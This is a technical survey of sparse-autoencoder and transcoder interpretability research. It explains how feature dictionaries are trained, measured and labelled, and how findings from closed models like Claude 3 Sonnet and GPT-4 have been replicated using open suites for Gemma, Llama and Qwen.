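# Open-model replications of feature findings first reported in proprietary language models

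## How a feature dictionary is trained and read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal state of a large language model into parts a person can name. It learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both models are closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments or examine the models' internal activations or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model computes). Other researchers have therefore looked for the same regularities in open models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can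 download and run. How much a match or a mismatch means depends a good deal on how each team trained its dictionary and named the entries.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from those before it. For every token it holds a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer makes two additions. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units known as neurons, adds the result of a computation on the vector at that one token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps, with $h$ running over the attention heads, as

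$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Each step only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running total of everything that earlier layers produced. It is called the residual stream. Its values for a given token at a given layer form an activation vector. The model that supplies the activation vectors for a dictionary is called the subject model.

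A single neuron can be hard to match to one concept because it may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for several years most of them considered these neurons the norm in language models. In 2026, papers such as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* renewed the dispute over that premise. There is even less reason to look for concepts in single coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could apply any invertible linear transformation to a residual stream vector and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates entirely but leave the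 model's behavior the same.

A feature is a concept that the subject model supposedly represents. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction $W_i$, and that a token's vector is the sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. The vector is linear in the strengths, but the strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways, as with a feature for whether a passage is about a bridge. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes several versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

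The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so the features interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and at −0.81 along the other two. A network can set negative values to zero and filter out small positive ones, so storing the extra features is worthwhile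 as long as two features seldom occur together. The theory therefore assumes that features are rare, and this rarity also helps a decomposition method recover them. Recovering five strengths from two numbers has no unique answer in general, but often has one if nearly all of the strengths are zero.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Training starts with a large body of text. Researchers run the subject model over it, with its weights frozen, and record the activation vector $x$ at one chosen place for each token; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion such vectors. The autoencoder then does three things to every vector. An encoder computes a score, the pre-activation, for each entry in the dictionary. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. A decoder adds up the directions of the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score:

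$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets, or biases. The training loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, usually plus a penalty for using too many entries. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce this loss, without using a list of concepts.

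Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both the entries of a dictionary and the concepts in the subject model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the entries "latents". The distinction is useful because a latent is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one.

Three sparsity rules account for most published dictionaries. The oldest combines the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the activations. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss is

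$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\ \text{pre-activation}_i).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise halve the penalty for the same reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. An L1 penalty is still larger for a strong activation than for a weak one, so training pushes all activations below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best, an effect called shrinkage.

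Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the others,

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2,$$

with the same offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ subtracted before encoding and added back after decoding. Activations no longer shrink, and the experimenter chooses the number of active latents outright instead of hunting for a $\lambda$ that yields it. On the other hand, a comma gets as many active latents as a technical term does.

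Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, let the number vary again. Their JumpReLU rule gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty counts active latents, whatever their strength:

$$f_i = z_i \, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

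where $z_i$ is the pre-activation, $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. A count moves in jumps, which makes the thresholds awkward to train: a tiny change in $\theta_i$ leaves the penalty on almost any single token exactly as it was, and gradient descent gets no signal. Averaged over many tokens the loss does change smoothly, because some pre-activations always lie near the threshold and cross it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that average slope from the pre-activations inside a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 this way. Their successors for Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2, keep the JumpReLU rule and add what *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists as a Matryoshka loss, which requires nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation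 on their own.

### An example with five latents

Take a three-dimensional activation $x = (1.36,\ 1.48,\ 1.00)$ and a dictionary with these five directions:

$$d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0),\quad d_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1),\quad d_3 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0),\quad d_4 = (-1,\ 0,\ 0),\quad d_5 = (0,\ -0.6,\ -0.8).$$

To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder in this example uses the same vectors as the decoder, and all biases are zero (a real encoder learns its own weights). Each pre-activation is then a dot product. For latent 1 it is $0.6 \times 1.36 + 0.8 \times 1.48 = 2.0$, and the five pre-activations are 2.0, 1.0, 0.2, −1.36 and −1.69.

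TopK with $k = 2$ keeps latents 1 and 2. The decoder returns $2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 = (1.20,\ 1.60,\ 1.00)$, which misses $x$ by $(0.16,\ -0.12,\ 0)$, a squared error of $0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04$. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 gives the same result. Also keeping latent 3 would remove the error but add $\lambda$ to the penalty, so on this token a JumpReLU dictionary has a lower loss without latent 3 whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.04.

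Plain ReLU keeps latent 3 because 0.2 is positive. Suppose this activation is a false positive, and the other latents have equally weak false positives on other tokens. The ReLU encoder can remove them all only by lowering every bias by 0.2, which also reduces the correct activations by 0.2.

| Sparsity rule | Latent activations | Active | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases at 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 3 | (1.36, 1.48, 1.00) | 0 |
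| ReLU, biases at −0.2 | 1.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (1.08, 1.44, 0.80) | 0.12 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (1.20, 1.60, 1.00) | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 0.5 | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (1.20, 1.60, 1.00) | 0.04 |

With two latents active, the ReLU dictionary has three times the error of the others.

### Measuring a dictionary

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, five in the example and up to tens of millions in published work. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Authors often also report how many latents are dead, which never activate over a stated sample of tokens, and how many are dense, which activate on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%.

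Variance explained measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations. Lieberum and colleagues report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the dictionary's mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the example were zero, that guess would have a squared error of $1.36^2 + 1.48^2 + 1.00^2 = 5.04$, and the TopK dictionary would leave $0.04 / 5.04$, or 0.8%, of the variance unexplained on this token.

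This figure weights all errors equally, including errors in parts of the vector that later layers don't use. Researchers therefore also run the subject model up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the language-model loss rises. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of this probability fell by about 10%. Lieberum and colleagues note that a given error raises the loss more in the residual stream than in the output of a single MLP, because everything that later layers receive passes through the residual stream. Figures from different places in a model are therefore not comparable.

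Some papers convert the rise into a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines loss recovered as

$$1 - \frac{CE(\text{spliced}) - CE(\text{original})}{CE(\text{zeros}) - CE(\text{original})},$$

where $CE$ is the language-model loss and "zeros" means that a vector of zeros takes the place of $x$. The scale flatters. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, and if that drives the loss from 2 to 12, a dictionary that raises it from 2 to 2.2 scores 98%. Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss on its own, relative to the compute that went into the subject model.

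None of these numbers means much alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a baseline that uses principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along perpendicular axes. This baseline reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of dimensions, so it simplifies nothing. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could also reconstruct perfectly by covering the whole space with latents. To compare dictionaries fairly, researchers need to measure their error at the same width and L0.

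### Putting names to latents

Training produces each latent as a direction and a number, without a label. To find out what a latent might represent, researchers run a corpus through the subject model and the dictionary and collect the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each latent they discuss. If all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge is the obvious label. But strong activations are a small part of a latent's behaviour, and a label that fits the top 20 passages may fit those with weaker activations badly.

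Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first record a dictionary's activations over 10 million tokens. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate a given latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. Explanations based only on the strongest examples are clear but too narrow, while those based on examples from every level of activation can be too broad to be informative.

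A second step scores the explanation by how well it predicts the latent's activation on new text. In simulation, the older method, a model that has seen only the explanation estimates the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. Paulo and colleagues add two tests that need less compute. In detection, a model uses the explanation to judge whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones. An explanation that names the right word but omits the context it needs can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. All three methods depend on including passages where the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues recall a case in which the true trigger was "don't stop" or "can't stop" but the explanation "stop" still scored highly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the match between label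 and text from 0 to 3, but only on text where the latent was active. Their grades therefore measure whether the concept is present when the latent activates, but not how often the latent fails to activate when the concept is present.

A low score may result from the latent, the model that wrote the explanation or the model that graded it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by scoring latents without explanations. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. A random guess is right 20% of the time. Newer systems instead put more work into the explanation. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, proposes hypotheses about a latent, tests them and revises them. Most of these scores concern the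 input text. To learn how a latent affects the output, researchers steer the subject model by setting the latent's activation by hand and observing what the model then writes.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model reached it. A transcoder has nearly the same architecture, but in the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it learns to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Its loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ holds its latent activations. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, and the influence of an earlier latent on a later one, along the direct path through the residual stream, is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit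 Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all of a model's MLPs jointly. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and may contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, so the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$, where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one latent, where separate transcoders for each layer might need ten. Ameisen and colleagues substitute these reconstructions for the MLPs to build what they call a replacement model, in which they trace which latents led to the next token on a single prompt.

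## The closed-model studies and the open dictionaries used to check them

Four studies published between October 2023 and March 2025, three by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, reported most of the patterns that researchers have since looked for in open models. All four describe their methods in enough detail to copy, but none came with the weights of its main subject model. How much else the companies disclosed varies by study.

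### The four studies and what they withheld

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Their dictionaries decompose the activations of these neurons rather than the residual stream. The dictionaries have between 512 and 131,072 latents, though most of the detailed analysis is of one with 4,096. Anthropic did not release the model's weights but put a browser online that shows, for 90 dictionaries, the passages that activate each latent and the latent's effect on the predicted token. An outsider can train a similar one-layer model on the same text, so the missing weights matter little here.

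In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended this work to a commercial product, version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. This was a chat model, which means Anthropic had trained it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, whereas a base model has only learned to continue text. The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Training on the residual stream took less compute because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer. Their findings about Sonnet cover only the middle layer, which they chose because they expected to find abstract features there.

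Anthropic withheld many details about Sonnet, citing safety and competition. The paper doesn't give the model's size, and its examples use a simplified tokenizer instead of the real one. Some of its plots have no units, so an outsider can compare the shape of a curve with one from an open model, but not its values. Anthropic also did not release the weights of the model or the dictionaries. It first published the study as a web page and posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so a citation dated 2026 may refer to this work on a model from early 2024.

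OpenAI disclosed more. In June 2024 Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They cut the text into passages of only 64 tokens, so the dictionary could not learn features that depend on text further back than that. They also trained dictionaries for a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019. OpenAI released the training code, the GPT-2 small dictionaries and a viewer for both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but not the weights of GPT-4 or of its dictionary, so outsiders can read passages that activate a GPT-4 latent but can't test the latent on new text. According to a footnote, every result in the paper either looked qualitatively similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 models or came from only one of the two. Some of OpenAI's claims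 therefore had an open-model counterpart from the start, but readers have to work out which ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents in total, after Ameisen and colleagues had developed the method on an 18-layer model. They drew an attribution graph for a single prompt at a time. Its nodes include the active latents and the transcoder's errors, and its edges show how nodes influence one another. They pruned whatever contributed little to the predicted token. They took Haiku's attention patterns as given, so the graph can't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

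A graph describes the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku. They test it by suppressing or activating groups of latents in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Anthropic put interactive versions of the graphs online but did not release the weights of the model or the transcoder. The selection of cases makes the work as hard to replicate as the missing weights do, because a selected case shows that a mechanism exists in one model on one prompt, and failing to find it elsewhere doesn't contradict that.

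The claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons has never rested on closed models alone. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the same method as Bricken and colleagues to small open models from the Pythia family, and published in September, a month before them. Both groups reached this result, though they looked at different parts of the model. Both also built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the Cunningham team describes the parallel work as "serving as a form of replication".

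### The open dictionaries

Training dictionaries for a modern model takes a lot of compute, so most outside researchers use ones that a few large teams have released. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) was the first large suite. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries for it, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0. The dictionaries cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus three layers of the 27B model. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and storing the activations took about 20 pebibytes of disk space. The training text followed the same mix as the first Gemma models' training data, which Lieberum and colleagues describe as predominantly English. The dictionaries performed worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, which matters when researchers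 use them to test claims about other languages.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained 256 dictionaries, one with 32,000 latents and one with 128,000 at each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. The dictionaries at one of the four places are transcoders for the MLP. Unlike Google, the team used public text, from the SlimPajama collection. They trained with the TopK rule and then replaced it with a fixed threshold, so the finished dictionaries work like JumpReLU ones.

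Google released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and four layers per model have dictionaries of up to a million latents. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models and some dictionaries that differ only in their random seed.

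Two groups at Alibaba added dictionaries for its Qwen models in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. The Qwen Team trained its dictionaries on its own text, using base models in all but one case. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries directly on the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. In June 2026 they promised to release the code and weights in the following months.

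The first four rows of the table describe the closed studies, and the others the open suites.

| Subject model | Base or chat | Where | Width | Training text | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Base | MLP neurons | 512 to 131K | The Pile | ReLU with L1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chat | Residual stream, middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | Not public | ReLU with L1 |
| GPT-4 | Not specified | Residual stream, five-sixths depth | Up to 16M | Not public | TopK |
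| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chat | All MLPs jointly | 30M in total | Not public | JumpReLU |
| Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | Base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | 16K to 1M | Not public | JumpReLU |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) | Base | Every layer | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama | TopK, then JumpReLU |
| Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | Both | Every layer | 16K to 1M | Not public, plus public chat prompts | JumpReLU |
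| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (Qwen-Scope) | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | Residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | Not public | TopK |
| Qwen3 (He, Wang and colleagues) | Chat | Every layer of 1.7B and 4B, first nine of 8B | 16K, 65K | FineWeb-Edu | JumpReLU |

The open suites cover many more layers, but the closed dictionaries are much wider. The widest Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the widest open ones in the table. Part of that gap may reflect a larger subject model, so the number of latents per dimension of the activation vector would be a fairer measure. Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size, so only a rough comparison is possible. The wider Llama Scope dictionaries have 32 latents per dimension. For 34 million latents to give the same ratio, Sonnet's residual stream would need about a million dimensions, and GPT-3's had 12,288. Sonnet's dictionary therefore almost certainly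 has far more latents per dimension than Llama Scope's. The million-latent dictionaries for the smallest Gemma 3 models come closer to Sonnet's ratio because those models have short activation vectors. A regularity that appears only in very wide dictionaries could be real in Sonnet and still be absent from most of the open suites.

The suites do let researchers run the same test on several unrelated models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, November 2026) examined how models choose an output language, using Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope on one base model each.

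### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as the published details allow. Outsiders can only approximate one for a closed model because they can't use the model itself. Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, came close with a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own paper. Nanda trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP of an open one-layer model, which differed from Anthropic's in its activation function, among other things, and found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. The match was incomplete because more than half of Nanda's latents activated very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction. Nanda also checked whether the latents simply corresponded to individual neurons. About 4% of the decoder directions were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten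 neurons, while the remaining 92% were spread over many. Outsiders can replicate the GPT-2 small part of OpenAI's study more closely because they can use the original model, code and dictionaries.

Nearly all work with the open suites is conceptual replication, which tests the same claim with a different model, method or measure. A successful conceptual replication supports the claim more than a repeat on the original model would, because it shows that the claim holds under different conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the claim may be wrong or true only of larger models, or the new dictionary may be too narrow or have been trained on unsuitable text.

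Anthropic had reported that attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder are sparser than graphs from a set of single-layer transcoders, meaning that they need fewer nodes and edges. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 and generally found the same. They plot results for the 1B chat model on one prompt, which begins "The National Data Authority (N" and leaves an acronym for the model to complete. Using Anthropic's measure of each node's influence on the prediction, they counted how many latents a graph needs to reach a given share of the total influence. The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer at every share plotted.

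McDougall and colleagues departed from the original in several ways. They studied a small open model, and to save compute they started the cross-layer transcoder from single-layer ones they had already trained. They also tried versions with a skip connection, a linear map straight from an MLP's input to its output, so that the latents didn't have to represent the linear part of the computation. The skip connection made the graphs sparser for both kinds of transcoder, and the cross-layer kind kept its advantage.

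Agreement across these changes is good evidence that the result is not specific to Anthropic's models or code, though one plotted prompt is weak evidence for a general rule. The result would also be expected to carry over, since one cross-layer latent can replace several single-layer ones in any subject model. The finding is largely about the tool, so its replication on Gemma lends little support to claims about what Haiku computes. A sparser graph also isn't necessarily more faithful.

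### Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

Sonnet and Haiku are chat models, but most of the open dictionaries were trained on base models. If chat training changes a model's features a great deal, that alone might explain a mismatch between Gemma 2 and Sonnet. Researchers have tested this by applying a base model's dictionaries to the chat model built from it. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that the dictionaries usually transfer, and the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope papers later reported larger tests.

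Lieberum and colleagues trained a second set of dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at three layers, to compare with those from the base model. They then had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts and replaced its activations with the reconstructions from each set. The base-model dictionaries raised the language-model loss only slightly more than the chat-model ones, but left more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The base-model dictionaries would miss those new features, which would increase their reconstruction error without much effect on the loss.

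The comparison is limited because Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat-model dictionaries on pretraining documents wrapped in conversation markers, not on real conversations. Features that activate only when the model is answering a user may have been rare in that text, in which case both sets of dictionaries would miss them. The small difference in loss shows that the base-model dictionaries are nearly as good as these chat-model dictionaries, which may not be the best alternative.

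He, Shu and colleagues ran the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 real conversations and tested all 64 of their residual-stream dictionaries. Only the two at the final layer became noticeably worse. At layer 15, inserting the wider dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model, with the same L0. These increases correspond to falls of about 15% and 9% in the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token. He, Shu and colleagues think the increase was smaller in the chat model because the chat text is less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary suits that model better. They had no dictionaries trained on the chat model to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much a dedicated one would improve on these results.

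In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues built on the success of transfer by starting with the base-model dictionaries and training them further on the chat model's own answers to prompts from two public collections. This saves compute and makes it easy to compare a latent before and after chat training. But because one latent began as a copy of the other, a matching pair is weak evidence that the base and chat models independently have the same feature.

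According to He, Shu and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues trained Sonnet's dictionaries on a chat model's activations, but with pretraining text. The nearest open equivalents are the Qwen3.5-27B dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope*, the Gemma Scope dictionaries for three chat-model layers, and the Qwen3 dictionaries of He, Wang and colleagues. In each case the developers ran a chat model on pretraining text or similar documents. All of these dictionaries are much narrower than Sonnet's.

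These transfer tests all measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but they don't check whether each latent's label that fits in the base model still fits in the chat model. The base-model suites are a reasonable substitute for testing claims about general properties of dictionaries, or about concepts that both versions learned from the same pretraining text. They are less suitable for features tied to an assistant's behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. A base-model dictionary had little chance to learn these features, and their absence would barely affect the loss on ordinary tokens.

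## Reconstruction error and concept coverage as dictionaries grow

Sonnet's widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the widest open ones, so a comparison between them depends on the effect of the extra width. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that reconstruction error falls smoothly as dictionaries grow, and Anthropic also found a rule for which concepts get their own latent. Results from open dictionaries confirm that wider dictionaries usually reconstruct better, but they give less support for any particular rate of improvement and very little evidence for or against Anthropic's rule.

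### The two scaling laws

To decide how wide to make Sonnet's dictionaries and how long to train them, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller ones, varying both, and recorded the lowest training loss they could reach with each amount of compute. This loss fell approximately as a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about the same factor. The best width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. They don't state the exponent, and their loss includes the L1 penalty as well as the squared error, so an outsider can check the shape of the curve but not its slope. They also call the loss an imperfect proxy for their goal of interpretable latents.

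Gao and colleagues found a power law in compute for GPT-4 too, although their smallest dictionaries were off the trend. They doubt that the best error for a given budget is the right target. People use a language model for its predictions but use a dictionary for its latents, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results for width $n$ and number of active latents $k$:

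$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k),$$

where the constants in the first term are $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\gamma = -0.042$ and $\alpha = -0.50$, and those in the second are $\eta = -0.085$ and $\zeta = -1.32$. Here $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained.

For $k = 32$, $\ln k = 3.466$, and for a width of $2^{17}$, or 131,072 latents, $\ln n = 11.78$. The exponent in the first term is $-0.50 + 0.901 - 0.200 - 1.715 = -1.514$, so the term is 0.22. The exponent in the second is $-1.32 - 0.295 = -1.615$, so that term is 0.20, and the predicted error is 0.42. At a width of $2^{24}$, about 17 million, the first term falls to 0.10 and the second stays at 0.20, for a total of 0.30. Using 128 times as many latents therefore reduces the predicted unexplained variance from 42% to 30%. The 30% figure is an extrapolation,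 because OpenAI lacked the compute to train its dictionary of that width to convergence and left it out of the series.

For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in width with exponent $0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$. The exponent is 0.16 at $k = 32$ and 0.22 at $k = 128$, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. At $k = 32$, doubling the width reduces the first term by only 11%, and halving it requires a dictionary about 70 times as wide. The formula holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

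The second term doesn't depend on $n$. Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss. They weren't sure there should be one, but including it made their fits substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. The name is a little misleading because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything. The term therefore describes how the curve flattens over the widths they could train rather than a true limit.

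An error of this size substantially worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their widest dictionary, its language-model loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on loss recovered, a measure that makes the error look smaller.

They also compared subject models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. With $k$ held at 32, a larger model needed a wider dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased. A dictionary for a small open model should therefore reconstruct better than one of the same width for GPT-4 or Sonnet. This offsets part of the width gap between the open and closed dictionaries, but nobody can calculate how much it offsets for Sonnet without knowing Sonnet's size.

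### Testing the width law on other models

Gemma Scope includes a series of dictionaries for studying width, trained on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of 9B. Its six widths double from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider dictionaries raised the language-model loss less at a given L0, but they did not fit a curve to the improvement. Differences in how close the dictionaries were to convergence would have complicated a fit. The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and all the others on 8 billion, whereas OpenAI estimated that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the dictionary's width. By that estimate, a dictionary of width $2^{19}$ needs about five times as many tokens as one of width $2^{15}$, but both were trained on 8 billion, so the series probably understates how well the widest dictionaries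 could perform.

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues compared widths of 32K and 128K at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the wider dictionaries again had lower error at the same L0. With only two widths, the comparison can't distinguish a power law from any other falling curve or show whether error eventually levels off.

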